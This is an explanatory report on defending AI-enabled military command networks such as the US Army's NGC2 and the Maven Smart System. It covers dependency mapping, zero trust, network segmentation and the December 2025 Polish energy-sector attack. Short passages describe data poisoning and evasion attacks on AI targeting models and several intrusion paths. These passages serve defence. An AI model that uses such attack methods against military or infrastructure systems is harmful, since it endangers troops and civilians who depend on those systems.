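# Defending military networks that run AI planning systems: layered protection, early warning, response and survival

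## What these networks are and how they are attacked

Command and control means the people, procedures and systems through which a commander directs forces. Most of it now runs over computer networks. Reports come in from drones, radios and patrols, a staff interprets them, and orders go back out. The US armed forces have added AI models to this process. An AI-enabled planning system is software that uses such models to combine reports, propose courses of action or draft plans for a military staff. It saves the staff time, but it also gives an attacker more to steal, break or falsify: the models, the shared data behind them, and the commercial cloud computers that host much of both. Defending such a network involves both ordinary computer security and the much older problem of keeping a headquarters working under fire.

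### One plan, from sensor to order

The main example here is the US Army's Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), an audit for the US Congress, describes four layers. The application layer holds the tools that officers and soldiers use. The data layer gives the tools a common source of information. The infrastructure layer supplies storage and computing, with or without the cloud, and the transport layer moves information between users by radio and satellite.

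An invented example shows how the layers work together. A corps, a headquarters directing several divisions, has to get an armoured brigade across a river before dawn on Friday. A drone films vehicles near one crossing site, a patrol radios that the eastern bank is soft, and a supply unit enters its fuel stocks on a tablet. All of this goes into the data layer, which in NGC2 runs on Lattice, software from the defence company Anduril. The Army is pairing Lattice with Foundry, a data system from Palantir, so that data can pass between computers at the front and the cloud, according to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline*.

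AI models then process the pooled data. One identifies a tank in the drone film, and another summarizes forty patrol reports in a paragraph. According to Breaking Defense's *Striveworks to build AI layer for NGC2 at corps level, Army says* (2026), the firm Striveworks is building the part of NGC2 that registers such models, validates them, sends them to units and monitors them in use. A planning application uses the models' results to propose a few possible crossings, with the time and fuel each would need. Staff officers compare them, the commander picks one, and the order goes to the brigade's tablets and radios.

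People still make the decisions, at least formally. *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025) describes trials in which models reviewed sensor data and nominated targets, after which the commander chose whether to order fire. But the models do much of the targeting work before the commander chooses. Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, whose 4th Infantry Division ran those trials, told reporters from Breaking Defense (2025) and other outlets, "Now it identifies that as a tank, which generates the fire mission."

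The river plan depends on infrastructure that staff officers don't look at while they work: servers in the command post, distant cloud data centres, satellite dishes, radios and private 5G masts. An attacker who cannot reach the plan itself can attack any of these.

### NGC2 and Maven in late 2026

NGC2 puts more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors behind a single interface, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. In October 2026 the Army agreed to pay nine companies $93.6 million for a year's work on applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). Army officials told Axios that every application goes through code scans and a risk assessment before soldiers use it. In 2025, an internal Army memo had sharply criticised the security of an early prototype.

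The prototype phase ended in July 2026 with an exercise in the Mojave Desert. Ellis's verdict was "functional but not optimized" (US Army, *Army leaders*, 2026). Lawrence (2026) reports in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* that some of the hardware did badly in the heat and soldiers cooled it with T-shirts soaked in ice water. The Anduril contract pays first for extending the data layer to I Corps, the Army's headquarters for the Pacific.

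For some time, some units will have much more of the system than others. In September, III Armored Corps in Texas began receiving only the transport and infrastructure layers, while I Corps was to get all four layers, starting with software in October (Lawrence 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). The commander of I Corps wants the whole formation equipped by the end of fiscal 2027, in September 2027. He told reporters that this depends on resources he does not control, and Congress had yet to settle the funding (Ceder 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*). GAO found a tentative goal of equipping 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but no detailed schedule of which units come when. Headquarters with the new network will therefore spend years exchanging data with headquarters that still have the old one.

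Published figures for the fiscal 2027 request vary. Axios gives $4 billion. Munoz, in *Pentagon budget 2027*, gives $3.7 billion, which also covers C2NOW, the programme to replace the Army's older field network. Ceder gives $904 million for research, development and scaling. Ceder's figure probably leaves out most of the servers, radios and satellite equipment, since Munoz reports that the infrastructure and transport layers take the largest share.

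The second example is Palantir's Maven Smart System. Unlike NGC2, which is one service's complete network, including its radios, Maven is a software platform that all the services use to combine intelligence and other data, mainly for choosing targets. A Pentagon official said its users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, during the war with Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). A memo in March ordered officials to make it a program of record, meaning a formally established acquisition program, by the end of that fiscal year. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

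A headquarters that depends on a commercial supplier can lose access to an AI model through an administrative decision, without being hacked. In September 2026, the Pentagon was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models within weeks, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

### Four aims of an attacker

**Stealing plans.** If an intruder copies the plan for a river crossing, enemy artillery can be waiting there. Copying the plan damages nothing, so headquarters may not notice the theft. Intruders can also steal the AI model itself. Saltini (2024), in *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, notes that attackers may infer secrets from a model's training data, or learn enough about how the model works to fool it later.

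An attacker can stop the system by encrypting its servers, flooding them with traffic or jamming the satellite link. The staff notice at once and switch to slower methods.

An attacker can leave the system running but corrupt its output without being noticed. Saltini describes two ways to do this that are specific to AI. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the examples a model learns from, so that it later misses real targets or labels friendly troops as hostile. In evasion, the attacker alters what the finished model receives, such as drone imagery that would have revealed a missile launcher. An attacker with no knowledge of AI can also corrupt the output by changing a database entry, such as a bridge's load limit.

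**Destroying the equipment.** Attackers can hit the command post, the antenna or the data centre with a missile or drone. Saltini's three categories (confidentiality, availability and integrity, the usual ones in computer security) leave this out. Defenders of a military network have to plan for it, and attackers have already struck commercial cloud sites in wartime.

Reliance on AI makes the third aim more dangerous than it used to be, because a false answer gives staff no cue to switch to a backup. Outages are obvious, and staff can rehearse for them. Axios reported that some soldiers in the Mojave lost access to parts of NGC2 for a while, and that others kept whiteboard maps in case their tablets failed.

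An officer who reads forty patrol reports may well notice that two of them disagree about the eastern bank, but a model's one-paragraph summary can omit the disagreement, so an officer who reads only the summary may have no chance to notice it. The purpose of the tool is to save time. The chief executive of Striveworks told Breaking Defense that its models can compress "hours of staff work into seconds", but staff spent some of those hours checking the reports.

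The shared data layer makes the problem worse. If the route planner, the fuel calculator and the map all take the bridge's load limit from the same store, all three will show the same false figure, and the match will look like confirmation. *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control* (Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues, 2021) argues more broadly that a command system tuned for speed may fail to recognise an unexpected event and go on recommending decisions just as fast. The argument is conceptual and concerns surprise more than sabotage, but a skilled saboteur creates this kind of surprise. The damage also continues after staff find one false figure, because they then have to question all the others.

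However, corrupting data in a way that helps the attacker is hard. The attacker has to know which figure matters to which plan, change it believably, and hope that no engineer inspects the bridge in person. Saltini calls integrity attacks the most prevalent form but gives no count, and her military examples are hypothetical. Silent corruption seems best treated as the aim with the worst consequences for a staff that trusts its software, but nobody has shown publicly whether it is also the most likely.

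### The defender's terms on one timeline

Five terms recur in this field.

- **Defence in depth** means several protective layers, arranged so that an attacker who defeats one still faces the others.
- **Active defence** means seeking out, misleading and disrupting intruders, as opposed to only blocking them. It happens chiefly inside one's own network.
- **Early warning** is information that someone is preparing an attack or has begun one, received in time to change the outcome.
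- **Response** covers what the defender does after finding an attack: stopping its spread, removing the intruder, repairing the damage.
- **Survivability** is the ability to keep performing the essential mission during and after attack, including physical attack.

The table places them on one attack against the river crossing. The events and times are invented.

| Time before the crossing | The attacker | The defender | Term |
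|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | tries stolen passwords at a software vendor | hears of it from an intelligence partner and has the vendor reset the accounts it can identify | Early warning |
| 20 days | gets in through an account the vendor missed | has limited that account to one application, with a further check before the data layer | Defence in depth |
| 10 days | steals an administrator's password, passes the check and copies the draft plan | notices nothing | (none works) |
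| 3 days | lowers the bridge's load limit in the database, and opens a decoy file on the way | planted the decoy, and now traces who opened it | Active defence |
| 3 days, an hour later | still has access to one application | locks the account, quarantines the application, restores the true figure and rechecks the plan | Response |
| The hour itself | jams the satellite link and sends drones against the main command post | issues the order by radio from a second command post | Survivability |

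Whether information serves as early warning or only as evidence depends on when it arrives. If the partner's report had arrived nineteen days before the crossing, it would have helped defenders hunt for the intruder but not keep the intruder out. Defence in depth appears in one row of the table, but engineers built it long before the events in the first row. In this story, the intruder got through it with a single administrator's password. The ten days between the break-in and the theft of the plan are also a long gap, since attackers with AI tools can move much faster.

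In the NGC2 tests, monitoring tools responded to unusual behaviour from one application by automatically quarantining it while investigators looked into it, an officer of the 4th Infantry Division told Axios. His account doesn't establish whether an intruder caused the behaviour. If the cause was an ordinary fault, the episode shows that the quarantine works but gives little evidence of whether it would catch a careful attacker.

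Survivability is a result, whereas the other four are activities, so a headquarters can fail at all four and still get the brigade across.

### How a headquarters differs from an office

Companies face intruders too, and much of their practice carries over. Several of its assumptions do not.

Armed forces keep information of different classification levels on separate networks, with controlled crossing points between them. This separation slows intruders, but it also makes it harder for defenders to gather every security log in one place and forces them to bring updates through the same crossing points. It also limits computing power. An official told Harper that the Pentagon cannot use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data.

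Office security tools also need a steady connection to check identities, collect logs and download patches. I Corps commands four divisions whose units may be thousands of miles apart, connected by links that an enemy will try to break. GAO reports that Army evaluators judged the NGC2 links resilient in a test in early 2026, but that the test did not fully stress them. The evaluators deferred testing how the data layer and cloud behave when links break until later events. This leaves unclear what a security check does when it cannot reach the server it relies on. An enemy who jams the link could lock out the staff if the check then refuses everyone, or gain access if it admits everyone.

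A corps in the Pacific has to share plans with allied forces, each with its own computers, accounts and rules about who may see what. The corps cannot patch or inspect those computers, but a false report that enters through one of them still reaches the corps's own planners.

The threat of physical attack makes some good security habits dangerous. Lawrence writes that even faint radio signals can bring drones onto a unit within minutes, as the war in Ukraine has shown. Security software that sends its logs by radio all day adds to those signals, so watching the network closely makes the headquarters harder to hide. Field conditions also make some security measures hard to use. An early version of the NGC2 tablet required soldiers to type long passwords repeatedly, in combat gloves, inside moving vehicles. Commanders pressed the vendors to let users log in once, with further controls running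 in the background.

The last difference is the deadline. A company that finds an intruder can often take a system down for days. The brigade has to cross before dawn on Friday, so cleaning the network by Saturday would be too late. Operators of power grids and pipelines face a milder form of this problem, since their customers need supply during the search. A commander may reasonably keep using a system with an intruder in it if losing the system would do more harm than the intruder could. Commanders can make that choice well under pressure only if they have already settled which tasks must not stop.

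## Deciding what must keep working

A vital function is a task the network must keep performing, at a stated minimum level, whatever else fails. A staff can identify its vital functions in four steps. First, they define each function as a result, such as "every brigade has an order it can carry out", because a server can be running while the orders are late or wrong. Second, they set the minimum level of service the mission can tolerate. Third, they trace every system, data feed, supplier and person the function depends on. Fourth, they rank the possible losses by their effect on the mission, so that the worst get money and attention first. The CI Fortify guidance on isolating essential services opens with similar steps.

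Engineers who protect power stations and pipelines have published a detailed procedure for deciding what must keep working. The US military has two others, designed for buying and testing its own systems.

### Idaho's method for utilities

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, began work on Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE) in 2016. After years of fixing weaknesses in energy systems, its researchers had concluded that nobody could patch them all (Oberhaus, *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering*, 2025). A CCE team therefore assumes that attackers will break in, and that they already have every password, understand the equipment and have whatever resources the attack needs (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, *CCE Phase 1*, 2020).

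In the first phase, the team picks the events that would do the most damage. It sets a threshold, such as an outage on the transmission lines that costs more than a million dollars to repair. It lists events that would cross the threshold, drawing on accidents, human error and storms as well as known attacks, and removes any that an attacker could not cause through computers. It then scores each remaining event 0, 1, 3 or 5 on each of six criteria, which are weighted from 1 to 3.

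Freeman and colleagues score an accident as their example. A new power plant lost power, and with it its control system. The auxiliary oil pump failed to start, the emergency pump failed too, and the steam turbine ran down without oil. Repairs and lost income came to $42 million. The score was:

3×1 (area affected) + 3×5 (duration) + 3×3 (breadth of attack) + 2×3 (confidence in the restored system) + 2×1 (safety) + 1×3 (cost) = 38

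The maximum is 70, so the event scores 54%. The first figure was low because the utility could supply its customers from elsewhere, but the repair took more than a month.

The second phase is mapping. For each high-scoring event, the team starts from the component an attacker would have to affect and works backwards, collecting diagrams, access lists, emergency procedures and the names of contractors and suppliers. In the third phase, the team plans the attack, writing down what the attacker must know, the easiest place to learn it (which may be a vendor's public website), and where in the system the attacker must be. Many attack routes pass through the same few choke points.

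In the fourth phase, the team tries to make the event impossible to cause by computer. Freeman and colleagues give the example of a storage tank with a pump controlled by a small industrial computer. An attacker who controls the computer can make the tank overflow, unless a separate float switch physically cuts the pump's power when the tank is full. They call such a device a protection. Where no protection is practical, the team uses mitigations, which help the operator detect an attack, contain it or recover.

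Idaho National Laboratory's *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering* (2021) reports that the laboratory reserves its top-level engagements for organisations whose services are highly critical to national security. Oberhaus counts more than 35 training and security engagements with utilities and defence installations. In one, a team studied thousands of miles of gas pipeline and narrowed the threat to a handful of compressor stations and digital assets. This is the developer's own account and does not compare utilities that used CCE with those that did not, so it is better evidence that CCE narrows the problem than that it stops attacks.

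A headquarters could use the first three phases with little change. The fourth is harder to apply because an attack on a headquarters usually spoils a decision, and no device like a float switch can stop a bad decision. The nearest equivalent is a check that doesn't rely on the network, such as a rule that an engineer must inspect a bridge before any tank goes onto it.

### Two military procedures

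The Pentagon, now officially the Department of War, requires a mission-based cyber risk assessment of the systems it develops. Its manual *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), in force since February, requires a working group to gather at least seven inputs: the system's design with its critical functions marked, current threat intelligence, a description of everything an attacker could reach, known vulnerabilities, earlier test results, the incident response plan, and the missions to examine. The group then analyses attack paths, assesses the risk to each mission and plays a wargame. Its report must contain detailed attack scenarios, ranked vulnerabilities, and recommended fixes and tests.

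The Department of War's *Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026) describes one way to do this. An operational team runs a realistic mission, an opposing team tries to stop it by cyber attack, and a leadership team oversees both. Analysts then plot each attack on a grid by likelihood and impact. The guide gives no steps for identifying critical functions. Planners have to develop that analysis with the system's engineers, so a headquarters that has never traced its dependencies has little to base the exercise on.

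The second procedure, the Cyber Survivability Endorsement, came out of frustration with checklists. In *Cyber Survivability for Future and Legacy DoD Weapon Systems*, a Joint Staff briefing, Pitcher and Andress (2021) write that testers found the same dozen vulnerabilities in almost every system, year after year. They say a system that meets 90% of the required security controls may be no more likely to survive than one that meets 70%, depending on which controls each meets. Under the endorsement, the office that wants a system rates the system's mission, likely adversary, dependence on networks and the impact of a compromise. The ratings yield a risk category from 0 to 5, which guides how many of ten attributes to write into the requirements. Pitcher and Andress proposed five to seven attributes for category 3 and six to nine for category 4.

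The attributes fall under four headings:

- Prevent: control access; make the system hard to detect; secure communications; protect stored information; partition critical functions from the rest; reduce and harden the points open to attack.
- Mitigate: monitor the system against a known baseline; manage its performance while it is degraded.
- Recover: restore it from a trusted source.
- Adapt: keep changing its configuration as threats and weaknesses change.

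The model wording leaves the numbers blank. For instance, it requires the system to return to a known good state within "xx hours", and the sponsor has to decide how many. Beling and Standard (2022), in *Developmental Test and Evaluation and Cyberattack Resilient Systems*, treat the attributes as high-level requirements that engineers must break down into measurable ones using the mission-based assessment.

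The endorsement's status is now uncertain. It was part of the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, the Joint Staff's process for vetting requirements. In August 2025 the Pentagon's leaders ordered that process closed and returned the work to the services, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. But the Pentagon's test office still offers help with the endorsement on its web page, the Department of War's *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace*.

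| | CCE | Mission-based assessment | Survivability endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A loss the organisation could not bear | A mission and a current threat | A system that someone plans to buy or upgrade |
| What staff must supply | Engineers, full system documents, backing from the top | Critical functions, intelligence, test results, people for a wargame | Four ratings and a choice of attributes |
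| Likelihood of attack | Set aside at first, then used to rank the fixes | Weighed together with impact | Enters through the adversary's rating |
| Product | Engineering changes, or plans to detect and recover | Attack scenarios, ranked weaknesses, tests to run | Requirements for a contract |

A headquarters that already has its software benefits most from starting with CCE, because that method includes the mapping. The wargame then tests the map against people trying to break it. The attributes are useful mainly as a checklist for the next contract.

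### A fictional corps headquarters

The figures used here for the corps from the river crossing are illustrative. Its headquarters has 400 users and issues a movement and supply plan every 6 hours, setting out who moves where, by which road and with how much fuel. A language-model assistant summarises reports and drafts orders, and a route optimiser picks roads and timings. Five data feeds supply both tools: own positions, stocks, weather, enemy reports and maps. The software runs at three computing sites, one of them mobile. At a minimum, the headquarters must still produce one plan every 24 hours by hand.

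The floor determines how long the staff can wait for a repair before they start planning on paper. Suppose a manual plan takes 10 hours to write and 2 to deliver. In the worst case, the network fails just as a new plan is due, when the last one is already 6 hours old. That leaves 18 hours until the deadline set by the floor. The manual plan takes 12 of those hours, so the staff can wait 6 hours before starting it.

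The limit for a data feed depends on how long its data stays usable. Stock figures stay usable for 24 hours, arrive every 6 hours, and take 4 hours to collect by radio. If the feed fails just before an update, the staff can wait 24 − 6 − 4 = 14 hours before they start calling the supply units. The same calculation gives the other feeds' limits in the table.

| Dependency | Who stands behind it | Tolerable outage | Oldest usable data | Substitute in the manual plan |
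|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model assistant | Model supplier | 6 hours | – | Officers read the reports and write the orders |
| Route optimiser | One contractor's engineer | 6 hours | – | Printed tables of march times |
| Own positions | Units' radio operators | 3 hours | 4 hours | Roll call by radio |
| Stocks | Supply clerks | 14 hours | 24 hours | Figures read out by radio |
| Weather | Forecasters outside the corps | 5 hours | 12 hours | Spoken forecast |
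| Enemy reports | Intelligence staff, allies | 2 hours | 3 hours | Written log, liaison officers |
| Maps, with road and bridge limits | Engineers, mapping agency | 6 hours | 24 hours | Paper maps, inspection on the spot |
| Computing sites | Cloud supplier, signals unit | One site: no fixed limit. All three: 6 hours | – | None needed |
| Links to the brigades | Signals unit, satellite operator | 6 hours | – | Voice radio, couriers |
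| Sign-in service (found by tracing) | Two administrators | None at first; 6 hours once the manual kit is on paper | – | Paper kit |
| Clock signal (found by tracing) | Satellite navigation | Days if it stops; none if it is false | – | Wristwatches, a time check by radio |

The staff's first draft had only the first nine rows, and it did not show that every tool, feed and site depends on a single service that checks who is signing in. Somebody found this by asking what each row needed in order to start. The draft had made it seem that the corps could lose two of its three computing sites, but if the sign-in service stops, all three lock their users out at once. The manual plan fails too, because the blank forms, march tables and list of radio frequencies are in a shared folder that also requires a sign-in. The staff can fix that part of the problem in an afternoon by printing those documents.

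Accurate clocks are a less obvious need. Computers keep fairly good time on their own, so losing the time signal does little harm for days, but a false signal does harm at once. Many sign-in systems reject a computer whose clock is wrong by more than a few minutes, which locks people out. The whole column of data ages also depends on correct clocks, because a wrong one can make a five-hour-old position look fresh.

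Utilities face this kind of risk too. Freeman and colleagues tell CCE teams to look for technology that an operator has installed everywhere, such as one model of remote control unit at every substation, and for outside suppliers that several plants depend on. A gas-fired power station with excellent security can still shut down if the pipeline company stops delivering gas.

Once the map is complete, the staff can rank the losses using the Idaho pattern. The criteria and scores are again illustrative. Delay to the plan and the share of units affected each have a weight of 3, confidence after repair and the safety of troops each have a weight of 2, and the maximum total score is 50.

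| Loss | Delay | Units | Confidence | Safety | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in fails for a day, manual kit locked behind it | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 42 (84%) |
| False bridge limit goes unnoticed | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 32 (64%) |
| Language-model assistant is down for a day | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 20 (40%) |

These weights follow the utilities' example, in which the size and length of an outage count for more than trust in the restored system. If the corps instead gives 3 to confidence and safety and 2 to delay and units, the first two losses tie at 38. A staff that copies a power company's weights will tend to underrate falsified data. The commander should settle the weights before anyone sees the scores, or people will adjust them until their favourite project ranks first.

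### Setting a floor without megawatts

A utility can measure whether it is meeting its minimum level of service. In the Idaho example, a shortfall of less than 300 megawatts of firm demand is a low impact and one of more than 1,500 is a high impact, and a meter can show how large the shortfall was. No instrument measures the quality of a plan. "One plan every 24 hours" sets a minimum for quantity only, and a staff could meet it with a plan that sends two convoys down the same road at the same time.

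The closest published model is a fictional emergency-vehicle dispatch system that *Assessing DoD Mission Resilience* (Sarah Standard, 2025) uses to teach military testers. After a compromise, the system must drop within 60 seconds into a limited mode that still reports vehicle locations no more than 10 seconds late and completes 90% of basic emergency communications. It also has a 15-minute limit for recovery once the threat is removed, but the wording could mean that it must start trying to restore itself by then or that it must finish, which shows that a requirement needs more than a number to be testable. These figures all describe how well information travels, not whether the dispatcher sent the right ambulance.

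The corps can go somewhat further by checking each plan for faults that make it unworkable. Its floor might read as follows, with illustrative figures:

- By 06:00, at least 95% of units have acknowledged an order with a route, a start time and a fuel allowance.
- No order takes a vehicle over a bridge that cannot bear it, puts two convoys on one stretch of road at once, or lets a unit run dry before its next delivery.
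- The plan states the age of the data behind it, and none is older than the limit in the dependency table.

A clerk with a map can check most of this without the software, but a timid plan that moves every unit one kilometre would pass. Two other measures catch some of what these checks miss. The first is the share of orders that units have to change within six hours of receiving them, though a change may be due to a surprise by the enemy rather than a bad plan. For the second, experienced planners grade manual and software plans during exercises without knowing which is which. This grading is slow and subjective, so it is better suited to setting the floor in peacetime than to monitoring it in war.

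The civilian analogy is also weak because customers want roughly the same thing from a power company every day, whereas a corps's vital functions change with the operation. Weather data, for example, may matter little during a week of refitting but a great deal on the night of a river crossing. The staff should therefore decide, before each phase of the operation begins, the minimum that must keep working during it.

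### How the map goes wrong

Dependency maps probably fail most often because they are out of date. A map starts to age when somebody installs the next update, and any of NGC2's dozens of vendors may issue one. The Department of War's test manual requires working groups to revisit their list of critical functions whenever the threat, the system, its surroundings or the mission changes. In a busy headquarters, at least one of those changes every week. Scanning software can keep the list of computers current, but it will not show that the only person who understands the route optimiser is a contractor's engineer who has gone home. A simple way to find errors in the map is to switch off one service during an exercise and see whether anything stops that the map does not include. Red teams do the same by simulating an attack.

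It is also a mistake to call everything vital, and scoring rules can encourage this. Pitcher and Andress allow several ways of setting the risk category, including the "high-water mark", in which the highest rating decides. Against a major power, the adversary's rating is 5 for every system in the corps, so the program that books meeting rooms would fall into the same category as the one that plans river crossings. Freeman and colleagues expect scores to bunch together and advise the team to redefine, reweight or drop criteria until the scores separate. For a headquarters, it may work better simply to ask the commander in what order to switch systems off, because people who will not agree that their system is unimportant can often agree that it should be switched off before somebody else's.

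An attacker who obtained a good map would know exactly where to strike. Freeman and colleagues therefore want a plan for protecting the information before the team collects any of it, with access limited to those who need it. They still judge that leaving the dependencies unmapped is more dangerous. The corps will also need the map most when the network is down, so each command post needs a paper copy in a safe, which staff would have to burn if the enemy got close.

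## Building layers that do not fail together

An intruder who wants to change the bridge's load limit in the corps's data has to get past several protections. A sign-in check covers the person and the device. Boundaries divide the network, reviewers vet the applications, and access rules cover each item of data. Logs record who did what, and data bound for a network at another classification level goes through a further checkpoint. Armed forces use several protections because each one misses something, but this helps little if an intruder can get past all of them with one stolen password.

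### One request for a bridge's load limit

Older networks checked people at the edge and largely trusted them once they were inside. A zero trust design assumes the network is already breached and checks every access request individually. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023), a draft guide from the US standards agency, lists what to check: the user's identity, role and location, whether the user is behaving as usual, the device's health and credentials, and the sensitivity of the data.

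Suppose a supply captain in the armoured brigade wants to know what the bridge can bear.

1. The captain signs in on a tablet with a card and a PIN. The tablet presents a certificate, a digital credential that identifies it as an Army device.
2. The captain taps the bridge on the map. The request goes to an enforcement point, a gateway in front of the data layer. The tablet has no other route to the data.
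3. The enforcement point passes the details to a decision point, a separate program that applies the access rules.
4. The captain's role covers road data, the tablet has the latest patches, and the request comes from the brigade's area, so the decision point allows it.
5. The enforcement point opens an encrypted session to that data and nothing else.
6. The checks continue during the session. If the tablet starts requesting every bridge in the corps's area, the decision point can end the session.

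The separation of the two points follows NIST's model, as explained in CyberDefenders' *What Is Zero Trust Architecture?*, a training firm's glossary.

These checks stop an attacker who has only a stolen password, because the attacker's laptop has no Army certificate. An intruder also gains nothing just by being inside the network. The checks are much weaker against malicious software on the captain's own tablet, which sends its requests under the captain's name from the right device and the right place. An officer with the right role who wants to leak the plan also passes the checks. Anyone who controls the decision point can rewrite the rules for everybody.

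### Zones, conduits and the attack on Poland

Segmentation means dividing a network into zones so that access to one does not give access to the rest. Microsegmentation gives each application its own zone. An intruder who takes over the corps's weather application should not be able to reach the route optimiser. But zones have to exchange some data to be useful. The weather application must send forecasts to the data layer, so an intruder who controls it can send false ones.

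Many factories and utilities plan their zones with IEC 62443, a series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems. A zone is a group of equipment with the same security requirements, and a conduit is a group of connections between zones that the owner protects together. The owner lists the equipment, divides it into zones, and gives each zone and conduit a target security level from 1, which covers casual or accidental misuse, to 4, which covers skilled attackers with large resources. The owner compares the target with what the equipment can achieve and adds protection where it falls short. In the corps, the sign-in service would need its own zone with a high target, since everything else depends on it.

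An attack on Polish energy sites on 29 December 2025 shows how such boundaries can fail. The *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published a month later by CERT Polska, the national response team, describes attempts to wreck equipment at at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers.

Many of the farms had divided their networks into segments. At every farm, however, the same device served as the firewall between segments and the entry point for remote users. It was reachable from the internet and did not require a second proof of identity from remote users. The attacker had administrator rights on the device and probably used them to obtain an account with access to every segment. Even without such an account, the attacker could have changed the device's settings to gain that access. Operators in the industry also tend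 to reuse accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen account may have given access to several farms. Finally, the attacker reset the devices to their factory settings, which erased traces of the intrusion stored on them.

Behind the firewall, many controllers still had their default passwords. The attacker logged in and loaded corrupted software onto some of them. The farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating electricity. Simple precautions helped in places. Where the staff's display computers had a different administrator password, the attacker failed to guess it and left those machines undamaged. At the large heat plant, the attacker used privileged accounts to send out file-destroying software, but security software on the plant's computers blocked it.

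A smaller heat plant, which supplies about 50,000 people, fared worse. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the attack to a wind farm whose mobile router connected to a private mobile network that the regional grid operator managed. The operator required all communication with the farm's control unit to use a simple serial link, which makes it harder to attack the operator through the farm. The farm complied, but nobody had set a rule for the router's administration page, and a second cable connected the router to the compromised firewall. The attacker used that cable to enter the private network, scanned it, found a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password, and got into the plant through it. After a week of reconnaissance, the attacker stopped the steam turbine and the water treatment, but the operators acted quickly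 and kept the heat on.

The owners had protected the conduit (the IEC 62443 term for a connection between security zones) in their network design but overlooked a parallel one. The private network also let any device connect to any other, a configuration that CERT Polska found to be common in Poland.

A corps can easily make the same mistake with its own radio and satellite network, because every unit on it tends to assume that the others are safe. CERT Polska advises owners who cannot check such a network's security to trust it no more than the internet, to keep the devices on it apart, and to permit only listed connections. The first two measures suit a headquarters well, but the list of permitted connections is harder to maintain. A turbine controller may exchange data with the same few machines for years, while a corps gains and loses brigades and moves its command posts during an operation.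 Someone has to update the list after each change, and a tired signals officer may be tempted to permit everything.

### Applications, data and the 2025 NGC2 memo

Inside the zones, protection depends on vetting the applications, controlling access to each data item, and keeping logs. An early NGC2 prototype had serious gaps in all three, according to a memo of 5 September 2025 by Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype.

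*Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, describes a system that let any authorised user open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or need, and did not log what they did. The system also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that reviewers still had to assess. "We cannot control who sees what," Chiulli wrote. Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* reports that the memo also criticised a "rush to get capabilities into the system". Anduril had boasted of a working prototype eight weeks after winning the contract.

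Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that the company had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said that no vulnerabilities had turned up in its platform. That could be true, but the memo's main complaints would still stand because they concern missing controls and other companies' applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said that the review had helped the program office and the vendor sort the vulnerabilities and "put mitigations in place" (Collins, 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*). His point is fair, since an Army reviewer found the problems while the system was still a prototype.

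None of these statements lists the fixes, so outsiders must infer them from how the system worked a year later. The clearest change is in vetting. Besides reviewing every application before use, security teams now scan software continuously as engineers add it and soldiers use it, and the Army has excluded vendors that could not meet its requirements, according to Axios. The monitoring that quarantined one application in testing suggests that someone can now see at least what applications are doing. The public accounts do not make clear whether each record now has its own access rule or whether the system logs every user's actions.

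Vetting catches known flaws and careless design. It can miss a flaw that nobody has discovered, or a harmful update from a vendor that passed vetting last month. The memo's vulnerability counts also need careful reading, because scanner findings are often unconfirmed. "Over 200 vulnerabilities requiring assessment" means that nobody yet knew how many an attacker could use.

For access control on each item, every record needs a label: its classification, which allies may see it, which units need it. The decision point compares the label with the user's role. The supply captain can then read the bridge's load limit but not change it, and an intruder using the captain's account gets no further. This fails when someone has labelled a record wrongly. It also fails when harmless records add up to a secret, since fuel deliveries, road closures and a request for bridging equipment may together reveal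 the crossing. (AI models that read and combine records for a user need protections of their own.)

Logs let the staff find out which account changed the load limit, when, and what else it accessed, but they do not keep intruders out. An intruder with a valid account may look ordinary in the logs, and one with administrator rights can erase them, as in Poland. The corps should therefore copy its logs to a machine that the network's ordinary administrators cannot alter.

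### Crossing between classification levels

Data that moves between a secret network and a less secret one goes through a guard, a computer that inspects each item before passing it on. A guard typically accepts only certain formats, removes hidden content such as embedded programs, and checks each item's label. If data only needs to move one way, engineers can install a data diode, hardware that physically cannot send anything back. A diode that lets drone video into the secret network prevents secrets from leaking out through it, but a malicious file can still enter with the video.

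Guards are good at blocking files of the wrong kind but poor at checking what the contents mean. A false load limit of 40 tonnes will get through because it has the right format and label. Guards are also less useful for free text, where a few ordinary words can reveal the date of an attack. A person may therefore need to read sensitive transfers, but a staff on a six-hour planning cycle may not have time for that.

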